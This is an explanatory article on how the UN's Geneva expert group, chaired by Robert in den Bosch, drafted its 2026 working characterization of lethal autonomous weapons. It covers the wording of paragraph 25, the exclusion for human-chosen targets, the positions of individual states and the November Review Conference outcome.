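# Robert in den Bosch and the definition of lethal autonomous weapons in the UN talks in Geneva

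## The Geneva talks, their chair and the status of the characterization

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, roughly, weapons that can select and attack a target without a person operating them. States have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and much of the argument has been about which weapons the term covers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch agreed on a description of these weapons, which appears as paragraph 25 of the group's final report. In den Bosch calls it a "working characterization", and it lacks the legal force of a treaty definition.

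### A treaty that runs on consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its main text contains only general provisions, and five annexed protocols set the rules on particular weapons. Austria, for one, would like to add a protocol on LAWS. In den Bosch said in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York, that the convention's membership is almost as important as its substance, because its 128 parties include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack.

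The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. A state can dislike a text and still let it through, as many did in September 2026. But any one state can also block a text that all the others want, so Panama has, on paper, the same veto as Russia or the United States.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties first asked in 2013 for an informal meeting of experts on the subject. In 2016 they set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. The experts speak for their governments. Observers such as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups may attend and speak but have no part in the decision.

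In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE its first three-year mandate. The group was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in the wording that the United Nations (2025) reprinted in the record of a later meeting. An instrument here is any text that states might adopt, from a binding protocol to a political declaration, and the elements are its building blocks. The last four words allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted none to work on the same sentences, but postponed the hardest question, which was whether the instrument would be binding. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a legally binding instrument, and in den Bosch pointed out in his New York briefing that this went beyond what the parties had asked of him.

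The parties wanted a report for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 and preferred that the work end a year earlier, but it took the full three years.

### How in den Bosch worked

In den Bosch is the Netherlands' disarmament ambassador and its permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. He told Reuters that the technology would overtake states that waited (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

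His main tool was a draft he called the rolling text. States made proposals at the first session of 2024, and at the second he presented a single document that combined them with the group's earlier work. He described it as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like and revised it after the formal sessions. By 2025 it had five parts, or "boxes": a working characterization of LAWS, the application of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland served as "Friends of the Chair" and collected reactions from delegations and capitals.

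A method like this makes delegations argue about wording, and Robert in den Bosch thought those arguments were worthwhile. In New York he asked whether an operator taking a device out of its box counts as human intervention. He said it probably does not, but that someone then has to write down what does.

He later summed up the process for the committee that prepared the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, has him counting 30 days of formal sessions, ten in each year, plus numerous informal consultations. In his view the rolling text had moved delegations away from political positioning and towards legal, military and technical questions. (Speech-recognition software produces these UN transcripts. They are not official records, and their exact wording needs some caution.)

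The months before the final session were busy. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes an online consultation with observers on 28 January. After the March session, a new rolling text came out on 5 June, followed later that month by two rounds of talks with the parties and one with observers. A draft final report followed on 7 July, then further suggestions from the chair on 11 August and three more consultations by the end of that month. In den Bosch went through these dates when he opened the final session and reminded delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026).

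Paragraph 25 stayed open almost to the end. The parties discussed it on 14 August, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate set of suggestions from the chair on that paragraph alone, dated 31 August. On 3 September in den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the whole report and, according to the UN transcript, asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone for the moment because he was still thinking about it. Some of the wording was therefore written only days before the agreement. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, though it did not name the paragraphs.

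In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the characterization should give the parties a common understanding of what they were talking about and stay useful for years. In 2025 he had also said that he would rather take longer over a "future-proof consensus" than settle for a quick fix with little support among the states that matter militarily. These goals favour general wording, because a text that listed the sensors or drones of 2026 would age quickly, and deciding every borderline case would probably have lost somebody's consent.

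### The formula, and why its scope matters

Aurel Sari quotes the opening sentence of paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In the agreed wording, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", where engaging means applying force. The engagement must be of a kind "that results in loss of life", and the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

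The sentence does not mention artificial intelligence or any other technology, so a system that runs on simple fixed rules could fall into the category if it has the capability.

Three subparagraphs follow. Subparagraph A covers cases where a human has already chosen or described the target. Subparagraph B covers the system's effects, and its use of the word "lethal" was disputed until the end. Subparagraph C covers the status of the characterization.

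Everything else in the agreed elements depends on this paragraph, because the later paragraphs apply only to weapons that count as LAWS. They prohibit some LAWS, require human judgment and control over the use of the rest, and call for measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 the foundation for all subsequent provisions and warned against reducing its scope.

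Some ships carry guns that detect incoming missiles and fire at them without waiting for a sailor. Militaries have had similar defensive systems for decades, and in den Bosch listed the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points of the debate. If such a gun falls outside the characterization, IHL still governs its use, as it does for every weapon, but the paragraphs on human control and any other rules specific to autonomy do not apply. A government that wants to keep a particular weapon free of new requirements can therefore oppose them openly or seek a definition that excludes the weapon, which attracts less attention. For this reason, even small changes to the characterization deserve close reading.

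### What "working characterization" means

News reports in September 2026 tended to treat the matter as settled. AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons. That description is fair for most purposes, but it overstates what happened in law.

A treaty's definition determines which weapons its rules cover for the states that have joined it. Paragraph 25 is part of a report by experts, which states do not ratify, so a government that fields a weapon clearly matching its characterization breaks no rule by doing so. During the first discussion of the revised draft on 3 September, France reminded the other delegations that the text was not a treaty and that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal said much the same and concluded that everyone could be flexible.

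In den Bosch removed one paragraph from the draft because some delegations would not accept "shall", which they read as treaty language, while the softer "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the matter for possible future negotiations.

The earlier drafts were even more tentative. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, presented its formulations as provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Adoption in September removed that condition. Under subparagraph C, however, the characterization is still without prejudice to future understandings, so later negotiators may reword it or remove systems that it now covers.

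Turkey made the most detailed statement on this point. Late on 4 September, Robert in den Bosch put on record how the group understood paragraph 25 and then offered the floor. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate delivered a statement written for the moment of adoption. The delegate said Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not alter existing ones. Turkey read paragraph 25 as descriptive and cited subparagraph C in support.

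Turkey's statement went well beyond paragraph 25. Turkey interpreted the word "must" in the report as reflecting duties that each state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks. It did not accept that the paragraphs in question reflect customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they have joined. It also repeated its view that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The delegate asked for the statement to go into the record, and in den Bosch agreed. No other delegation then asked to speak.

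This reading comes from one state, Turkey, and cannot change the text. Its narrow point about paragraph 25 is hard to fault, though, because the chair's own label and subparagraph C support the same conclusion. The value of the characterization is more practical. All the parties let it pass, so a government that wants a different scope in the next round will be arguing against wording it has already accepted.

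### From the report to the November decision

Robert in den Bosch had told delegations in March that he did not envisage recommendations on what should happen after the group's mandate ended and would leave that to the Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. The group's final report did include two modest recommendations. It asked the conference to consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to the result of future discussions, and to decide by consensus how the work should continue.

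Many governments wanted more than that. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By the day the report was adopted, the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text fell short of the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a new law.

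At the preparatory committee, a week after the report's adoption, Russia's delegate welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. But he also said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that any new group should remain a forum for discussion. China also welcomed the report and asked only that the next mandate be acceptable to all.

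The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on Saturday the 21st. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, says that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union, and used the consensus rule to block formal negotiations all week. The other delegations carried on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries favoured, according to the Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

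The compromise gives a group of government experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on LAWS under IHL. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be binding or optional. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a mandate to begin drafting and a significant step forward. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are defensible, because the experts, who had spent three years on elements "of an instrument", may now write the instrument itself, but there is no agreement on what kind of instrument it will be.

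Endorsing the elements and setting a new mandate are separate decisions, and the accounts of that night focus on the mandate. They do not establish whether the conference has now endorsed paragraph 25, which already has the consensus of the experts. The voting rule has not changed. According to the Guardian's account, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the parties are to elaborate the new instrument "by consensus", so each of them can block any scope it cannot accept.

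## What the machine must do without a human

The first sentence of paragraph 25 describes an attack in which a system identifies, selects and engages the target without intervention by the person operating it. Governments had brought their own definitions to the talks, and these differed widely on how much the machine must do without a human.

### The American, Chinese and Russian tests

The United States relies on Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the current version, a weapon is autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces an earlier wording with "human operator". Deleting "human" changed little, because the directive defines an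 operator as a person. The earlier wording also expressly covers weapons that a human supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets on their own. Weapons that engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected count as semi-autonomous.

Several weapons in service are autonomous by this test. The Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own, has protected US Navy ships since 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that is itself the warhead), circles over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at a radar that matches. A HARM missile that a pilot fires at a particular radar is only semi-autonomous, because it homes in on a target that a person has already chosen.

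The United States introduced these definitions at the GGE's first session in a working paper, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). It advised the group to identify characteristics rather than negotiate a definition. In a later submission to the UN, the United States argued that the important question is whether people rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. It thought a definition based on levels of autonomy or technical criteria could soon be obsolete.

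China's test is much harder to meet. In its working paper for the April 2018 session, China lists five basic characteristics. The weapon is lethal, and it carries out its whole task without human intervention or control. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. Finally, it learns from its surroundings, and its abilities grow beyond what humans expect. In 2022 China applied the same list to a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

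If a weapon must have all five traits, probably nothing in service qualifies. The Phalanx doesn't because its crew can switch it off, and the Harpy doesn't because it attacks only radars. Nobody can recall an old landmine, and it reacts to a child as it does to a soldier, but it doesn't qualify either because it never learns.

Russia's working papers describe LAWS as fully autonomous unmanned technical means, other than munitions, for carrying out combat and support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for munitions excludes the Harpy. The Phalanx is hard to call unmanned or fully autonomous, because it sits on a crewed ship whose sailors activate and supervise it. The definition therefore covers mostly future systems, such as a robotic vehicle that patrols and fights with nobody controlling it. A government can accept quite strict rules for these systems without giving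 up any weapons it already has.

Governments that agree on the verbs in a definition can still disagree about whether a particular weapon fits it. Sari recounts that in 2018 the United Kingdom said the Phalanx can detect a target from parameters its controller specifies but cannot both detect and select one on its own reasoning. The Phalanx therefore selects targets under the Pentagon's test but not in the British view.

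### From two verbs to three

Many functions of a modern weapon are automatic, including navigation and self-diagnostics, but the talks were never about functions like these. In 2014 the ICRC proposed concentrating on a weapon's "critical functions", the ones that raise legal and ethical concerns. It first listed four: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it merged most of these into "select", which it defined to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The GGE separated identification from selection in 2019, when it agreed on a conclusion about autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target".

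In den Bosch started with two verbs, "select" and "engage". His draft of 26 July 2024, which appears in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) by the disarmament group Article 36, described a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target" "without further intervention by a ...". "After activation" and "further" echo the American directive, which has "once activated" and "further" in the same places. Article 36 welcomed the wording as reflecting growing agreement.

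A month later the draft covered systems that "identify, select and engage a target, or support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, the final clause, which was new, could include a surveillance drone that finds targets for a separate weapon. In den Bosch removed that clause in the version of 8 November 2024, which covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target".

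The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, reported that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the November text and that the text resembled the Pentagon's definition. The two are similar, but the consensus was weaker than it sounds, because the quoted phrase comes from the standard preface to the drafts and the November wording lasted six months.

The May 2025 text dropped "identify" and returned to the test "can select and engage a target". In den Bosch explained that identification usually has to come before selection and that "select" includes it. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the September session, called this version sufficient and asked states not to restrict it further. Many delegations also preferred it because they thought it left fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of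 targeting, and feared that the shorter text would blur the boundary with weapons outside the group's mandate.

The ICRC, which had itself merged the two functions ten years earlier, proposed bringing "identify" back. On 5 September 2025, the last day of that session, delegations discussed a text that used all three verbs and defined identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a predetermined profile. The December 2025 draft kept the verb but dropped the definition. "Identify, select, and engage" stayed in the June 2026 draft and became "identifying, selecting, and engaging" in September, still without a definition of "identifying" or "selecting".

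By then most of the argument was about other words. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the three-verb draft "workable and principled". Nigeria, which attended the final session as an observer, praised the draft as functional and technologically neutral, according to the United Nations transcript.

Both "after activation" and "further" had been removed from the text by November 2024. A reference to activation returned in the text of 5 September 2025 as "once activated", the Pentagon's exact wording, but was gone again by December. The adopted sentence, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, contains neither "once activated" nor "further".

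A human always switches a weapon on, or at least launches it. The word "further" makes it plain that this first act does not count as the intervention that takes a weapon out of the category. Without that word, a government could argue in bad faith that pressing the start button is an intervention, and then hardly any weapon would be autonomous. (In den Bosch's question in New York about taking a device out of its box raised a version of this problem.) The drafts of November 2024 and December 2025 avoided the problem by referring to intervention "in the execution of these tasks", which do not include switching the system on. The adopted sentence has neither wording, although both were clearer and had appeared in the negotiators' own drafts. The bad-faith reading is still a poor one, since the sentence lists three things that the machine does and activation is not among them.

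### Who the human is

The description of the person changed almost as often as the verbs. The July 2024 draft referred to a "human operator" and the November draft to a "human user". The text of 5 September 2025 returned to "operator", which stayed in the December draft. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that Robert in den Bosch listed replacing "user" among his changes at a consultation in January. The June 2026 draft used "a human operating the system".

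The change to "a human being" is grammatical. South Korea's delegate supported it on 31 August and attributed it to the United States, "one of the masters of the language". China had no objection the next day, according to the United Nations transcript.

Dropping "user" is a more substantive change. A commander who orders a strike uses a weapon without touching it, whereas "operating the system" describes what a person does, whatever their rank. That wording also excludes the engineer who wrote the software years earlier. Subparagraph A covers more people, including those who plan or decide upon an attack, so a commander's choice of target can matter there even if the commander never operates the system.

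### What "and" and "or" do to the test

The letters I, S and E stand for identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. To show the effect of the different verbs, the table applies each test to two ways of dividing these functions between a human and a machine. It assumes that the machine cannot perform the function that the human performs.

| Draft | Test | A human identifies; the machine selects and engages | A human selects; the machine identifies and engages |
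|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | S and E | Covered | Not covered |
| November 2024 | (I or S) and E | Covered | Covered |
| May 2025 | S and E | Covered | Not covered |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | I and S and E | Not covered | Not covered |

The November 2024 test is the widest. Article 36 approved of it in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* as broadly capturing the systems that states must regulate. Read literally, though, its "and/or" includes even an ordinary homing missile. When a pilot selects a radar and the missile recognizes and strikes it, the missile has identified and engaged a target.

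The version with three verbs joined by "and" is the narrowest, because it excludes any system that lacks one of the three functions. At the first session of 2025, its supporters cited the group's 2019 conclusion as authority for "and", but Sari notes that the conclusion has "or". Delegations had sometimes been careless with these words before. Draft articles submitted by Australia and several other countries list the three functions with "and" in the preamble but as alternatives in article 2.

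The objection to "and" is that an army could give a human a token part in one function and claim that the weapon is no longer autonomous. For instance, a technician might click to confirm every contact on a screen, so that the machine officially identifies nothing. In den Bosch wrote in his summary of the September 2025 session that many delegations were worried about loopholes in general. Human Rights Watch raised this worry about the December draft, saying that "identify" could be used to narrow the scope, and some observers at the January consultation doubted that the new subparagraph A solved the problem. On the other side, Sri Lanka told the March 2026 session that identifying and selecting are two distinct steps.

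The July 2024 draft extended the characterization to weapons that require "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 supported this as a protection against bad-faith interpretations. The sentence was no longer in the text by December 2025.

### The chair's answer

In den Bosch replied that people were using "identification" to mean several different things. His background paper on the critical functions, dated 5 September 2025 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, distinguishes three of them. Some identification takes place during development, before anyone activates the weapon. After activation, identification in a broad sense can mean anything from finding entirely new targets to matching sensor data against a stored profile. In a narrow sense, it means only recognizing the particular target someone intended to hit.

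Sari finds at least five senses of "identify" in the group's papers, and the Harpy drone helps tell them apart. The weakest is detection, when the drone's sensor picks up a signal against the background. The second is profile-matching, when the drone compares that signal with its library, and Sari considers this the dominant sense now. Two other senses cover work done by people, who chose much earlier which radars to put in the library and also had to classify those radars as lawful military objectives. The fifth sense, recognizing one intended target, fits the HARM missile but not the Harpy, because nobody has picked a particular radar for the Harpy to attack.

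If every kind of human identification counted as intervention, the Harpy would be exempt because of its library alone, and almost any other autonomous weapon would be exempt because of its target profile. Subparagraph A prevents this. Under its first version, from December 2025, a system stays within the characterization even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". According to In den Bosch's summary of the March 2026 session, it was added for fear that "identify" would narrow the scope too much or open loopholes.

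On the day of adoption he went further and put on record, according to the United Nations transcript, that a system remains covered if humans fix only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. He also said that the whole characterization depends on what a system can do. This rules out the simplest form of the trick, because a weapon that can perform all three functions stays in the category even when a human performs one of them.

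The technician with the mouse is a harder case if the manufacturer has built the system so that it cannot proceed without the click. The machine then lacks one of the functions, and the capability argument no longer applies. Subparagraph A is about humans who set parameters in advance, whereas this technician approves targets one at a time. Perhaps each approval is a real human decision and the weapon belongs outside the category. But someone who approves a hundred contacts an hour may be deciding very little, and the sentence on nominal input would have covered this situation.

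### Does "select" already include "identify"?

Sari thinks the group should have gone back to two verbs. In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which the Lieber Institute published six days before the final session, he urged delegations to drop "identify" and read "select" as including it, as in den Bosch had done in May 2025.

Sari starts from how armed forces choose targets. In NATO doctrine, selection is a long process of narrowing down. Political guidance determines which sets of targets can be considered. Staff then locate and describe candidates, test the intelligence behind them and check that each is a lawful military objective. Just before the strike, operators confirm that the object is the one they validated. Identification happens throughout, and humans do much of it even when the weapon used is autonomous. Sari concludes that neither selection nor identification belongs wholly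 to the machine or wholly to the human, so a list of verbs is the wrong way to separate their roles. He would ask which tasks people perform before activation and which they delegate.

He also argues that the cases in the table make no practical difference. If humans make all the selection decisions, the machine is attacking preselected targets, and subparagraph A already excludes it. If humans do all the identifying, down to the specific object, he thinks the machine is in practice also attacking preselected targets.

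The first half of this is convincing, and the homing missile is the obvious example. The second half is weaker. Suppose that an operator has confirmed ten vehicles as enemy rocket launchers, and a drone with three missiles works out which of them to hit and when. Nobody has chosen those three. Sari himself points out in his working paper that Additional Protocol I uses "select" for a choice of this kind, among objects that the attacker has already identified as military objectives. Article 57(3) requires the attacker to pick the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. It seems odd to treat that choice as a detail. (Subparagraph A may well exclude this drone anyway, on the ground that the operator determined the group, but that is a separate argument.)

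Putting everything into "select" creates another difficulty. If selecting includes identifying, a human who identifies has done part of the selecting, so the argument about token humans applies to "select" too. This also makes "Covered" in the table's May 2025 row doubtful. Sari believes that the inclusive reading answers the objection, but it does so only when combined with a rule about which human contributions count. He relies on subparagraph A for that rule, and he wanted the group to keep it.

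He is probably right that the third verb adds nothing useful, but he has not shown that it does much harm as long as subparagraph A accompanies it. The text includes "identify", as some delegations wanted, and a sentence limiting its effect, which addresses the fears of others. If later negotiators weaken that sentence but keep the three verbs, a weapon could fall outside the category just because a human loaded a target profile.

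## When a human choice of target takes a weapon out of the category

People decide something about the targets of every autonomous weapon, even if they only load a library of radar signals. Under subparagraph A of paragraph 25, a weapon leaves the category if the personnel behind an attack have determined the specific target or a specific group of targets, but not if a human being has merely set potential targets or their characteristics.

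### The profile rule and the exclusion

Subparagraph A of the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained only the rule about target profiles. In den Bosch suggested an exclusion in March 2026, and the June draft included one. Delegates read parts of the text aloud on 31 August, according to the United Nations transcript. In that version, the profile rule covered a human being who determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The exclusion covered "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" when they determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". In den Bosch repeated the key phrases of both sentences just before the adoption on 4 September, so the text kept its basic structure.

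The two sentences refer to different people. Any human can set a target profile, including an engineer who knows nothing about the attack, but only the personnel involved in a particular attack can trigger the exclusion. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by describing its targets in great detail.

Brazil thought the exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that guide themselves to a target after launch. Norway thought that some delegations also wanted to exclude close-in weapon systems like the Phalanx. It saw no harm in covering them, since they raise few concerns about human control. It called the June text "a marked step back" and would have preferred the category to include weapons that run for a long time or over a wide area, even if a human chose the target.

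The exclusion does little for the Phalanx, however. In automatic mode the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria, and no sailor picks a specific missile. The Czech delegate warned against covering air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, yet supported the distinction between target parameters and specific targets. That distinction leaves most of these systems where they were. (Whether a gun that shoots at missiles is "lethal" is a separate question.)

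China wanted to delete the profile rule because it was vague and might cover missiles that humans direct. In den Bosch warned strongly against removing either sentence. Israel suggested a narrower change, returning to "a set of characteristics of potential targets", because it feared that determining a set of potential targets sounded too much like determining specific ones. This concern about the wording was fair, since a list of ten confirmed bunkers is also a set of potential targets.

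### "And the moment of engagement"

On the morning of 31 August, Brazil described a loitering munition that an operator directs at a specific target but that may search for hours or days before striking. By then, the situation may have changed completely. Brazil thought such a weapon raises practically the same problems as an autonomous one, particularly if it attacks people. It proposed that the exclusion apply only if personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates.

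In den Bosch put a shorter version on the screen that afternoon, "and the moment of engagement". According to the United Nations transcript of the session, he was thinking of systems that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Singapore objected, taking the phrase to mean that an operator must specify the exact time of impact, which is impossible even for ordinary missiles and torpedoes because their targets move. The United Kingdom shared this concern and proposed "circumstances of engagement", which Brazil accepted and many other delegations supported. India asked where that term came from and what determining circumstances would mean, and wanted to leave the issue to the later paragraphs on limiting a weapon's operation.

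The United States found both phrases hard to understand and suggested "the timing of the attack". This wording would let personnel set time limits without knowing the exact second of a strike, and it repeated the word "attack" from the same sentence. Japan preferred this version, and Brazil was willing to replace "engagement" with "attack".

The next morning, Singapore proposed a weaker condition. Its delegate argued that nobody can determine the weather or what an adversary will do, so personnel should only have to "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea supported this. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Brazil replied that the change would defeat the purpose of its proposal, which was to stop states from excluding a weapon when its target is known but the circumstances of the attack are unpredictable. Brazil's concern was reasonable,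 because any competent planner takes the expected circumstances into account, and so hardly any attack would fail Singapore's test.

Israel opposed this condition. In its view, the essential question is who determines the target, and once personnel have done so, a human has already made the critical judgment. China said that weapons have been "activated passively" since the First World War and that their operators cannot know when they will go off, so a requirement to fix the moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the category. It suggested saying that the moment "may also be taken into account", depending on the operational context, or, failing that, deleting the phrase.

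### Why a further condition widens the category

Turkey explained the effect of the addition most clearly. With it, a weapon leaves the category only when personnel determine both the target and the moment, rather than the target alone. Fewer weapons can meet both conditions, so more remain in the category. Turkey opposed the addition for this reason, while Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text and asked the chair to confirm that both conditions had to be met.

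Belgium had the opposite worry, that the new words would exclude autonomous weapons as soon as a human had predetermined both the target and the circumstances. Those weapons would be excluded, but they already were under the earlier wording, which required a human to have predetermined only the target. The added words could exclude more weapons only if "and" introduced a second, separate ground for exclusion, which would be a strange reading of the sentence. Belgium's concern is in effect an objection to having an exclusion at all. Nigeria also feared that the phrase could broaden the exclusion, and the same answer applies.

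Bangladesh's criticism is more serious. If an operator can satisfy the condition by setting a long window of time, the machine still determines when to strike within that window. The condition would then achieve little, although it would not shrink the category.

The opponents also overstated the addition's effect. A weapon that the exclusion does not cover is a LAWS only if it also meets the opening sentence of paragraph 25. An anti-ship missile that can attack only the ship its crew designated cannot select a target, so it is not a LAWS even if nobody knows when it will hit. The cruise missile in India's example is probably not a LAWS for the same reason.

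China's example fails for a different reason. Someone who lays a mine chooses neither when it explodes nor which person or ship sets it off, so the mine never qualified for the exclusion, with or without a timing condition. If simple mines are outside the category, it must be because a pressure switch does not identify or select anything. The timing condition mattered for weapons that can choose their own targets but have received a specific one from a human, like the loitering munitions Brazil had described.

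In den Bosch promised a new version for informal talks on the evening of 1 September, and two days later he was still thinking about the paragraph. On the day of adoption, he explained the exclusion entirely in terms of who determines the targets and did not mention moments, timing or circumstances. Turkey, which had opposed the addition, said that day that it was not going to talk about paragraph 25 and was ready to join the consensus. Both facts suggest that the group dropped the timing condition or weakened it considerably, but do not prove it.

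### What counts as a specific group

The word "group" caused a separate argument. If an operator tells a drone to attack tanks, and "tanks" counts as a specific group of targets, the exclusion cancels the profile rule and many of the weapons that prompted the talks fall outside the category. Pakistan pointed out that military personnel usually determine groups by their characteristics. Its main example was a munition that is sent against a class of objects over a wide area for a long time and selects its own targets.

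The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets", so that each member of the group would have to be a specific military objective. In den Bosch refused, saying that if every member is an individual target, the word "group" adds nothing and the text might as well read "the specific target or targets". Mexico proposed that wording, and Austria and Switzerland were open to it.

The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and explained it on 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript. It means a group that the personnel themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they have chosen only a category or class of target, the profile rule still applies and the weapon stays within the definition. This gave Pakistan most of what it wanted. The explanation is not part of paragraph 25, but no delegation contested it when he invited them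 to speak.

Norway had offered a stricter reading on 1 September, after hearing the chair's explanations. In its view, the exclusion covers one highly individualized target or one highly individualized group. The group's members must be together in space and time, but nobody needs to have singled out each of them.

If an operator has identified a single vehicle by its licence plate, the vehicle is a specific target on either reading, so a weapon sent after it is outside the category. A weapon sent against "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is also outside the category, even if the weapon chooses which of the tanks to hit. A convoy fits the chair's example of a formation, and its members share a place and time, as Norway requires. The drone with three missiles for ten confirmed rocket launchers, from the discussion of "select" above, is therefore outside the category if the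 launchers form a group that the operator identified.

The case is harder when the targets are three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield. Norway used this example and put the weapon in the category, because the combatants are more than one target and do not form a group in one place. The chair's explanation seems to exclude the weapon, since the personnel have determined all three targets and he did not require them to be close together. Norway's reading also has odd consequences. It would include one drone sent after all three combatants but exclude three drones sent after one each. It would also include a weapon whose operator has named all three targets, but exclude one whose operator points at a convoy without knowing what is in each vehicle.

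An order to attack any enemy tank in an area clearly leaves the weapon in the category, whichever reading one adopts. The case is less clear if an operator watches five tanks in a field on live video and orders a strike on all five, because the operator has arguably identified a formation. If the order instead covers every tank that enters the field before the next morning, the operator has set only a class and an area. A sensible test is whether a new object could become a target after the humans have made their decision, since the machine would then be selecting that target.

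### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

New objects can easily become targets of the Harpy after launch. Its crew can send it into an area without knowing where any radar is, and it abandons an attack if the radar it has found stops transmitting. It therefore stays in the category under the profile rule.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. Aurel Sari describes its automatic target recognition in his essay for the Lieber Institute. Before a strike, the bomb learns the visual features of types of target, and in flight it compares them with the images from its seeker. If it is used to find any object of a given type, it falls within the category, as the Harpy does. The exclusion applies if the planners have chosen a particular launcher and the bomb uses recognition only to find that launcher again.

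The bomb can also attack secondary targets under a policy set by its user. If the user specifies another launcher, humans have determined that target too, but if the policy allows any launcher nearby, they have determined only a class of targets. The same bomb could therefore be outside the category on one mission and inside it on the next, which is somewhat at odds with the chair's view that the characterization depends on what a system can do.

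### Who verifies the target, and when

The law of targeting gives a reason to draw the line at the specific target. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must take every feasible step to check that the targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed, a task he calls individuation.

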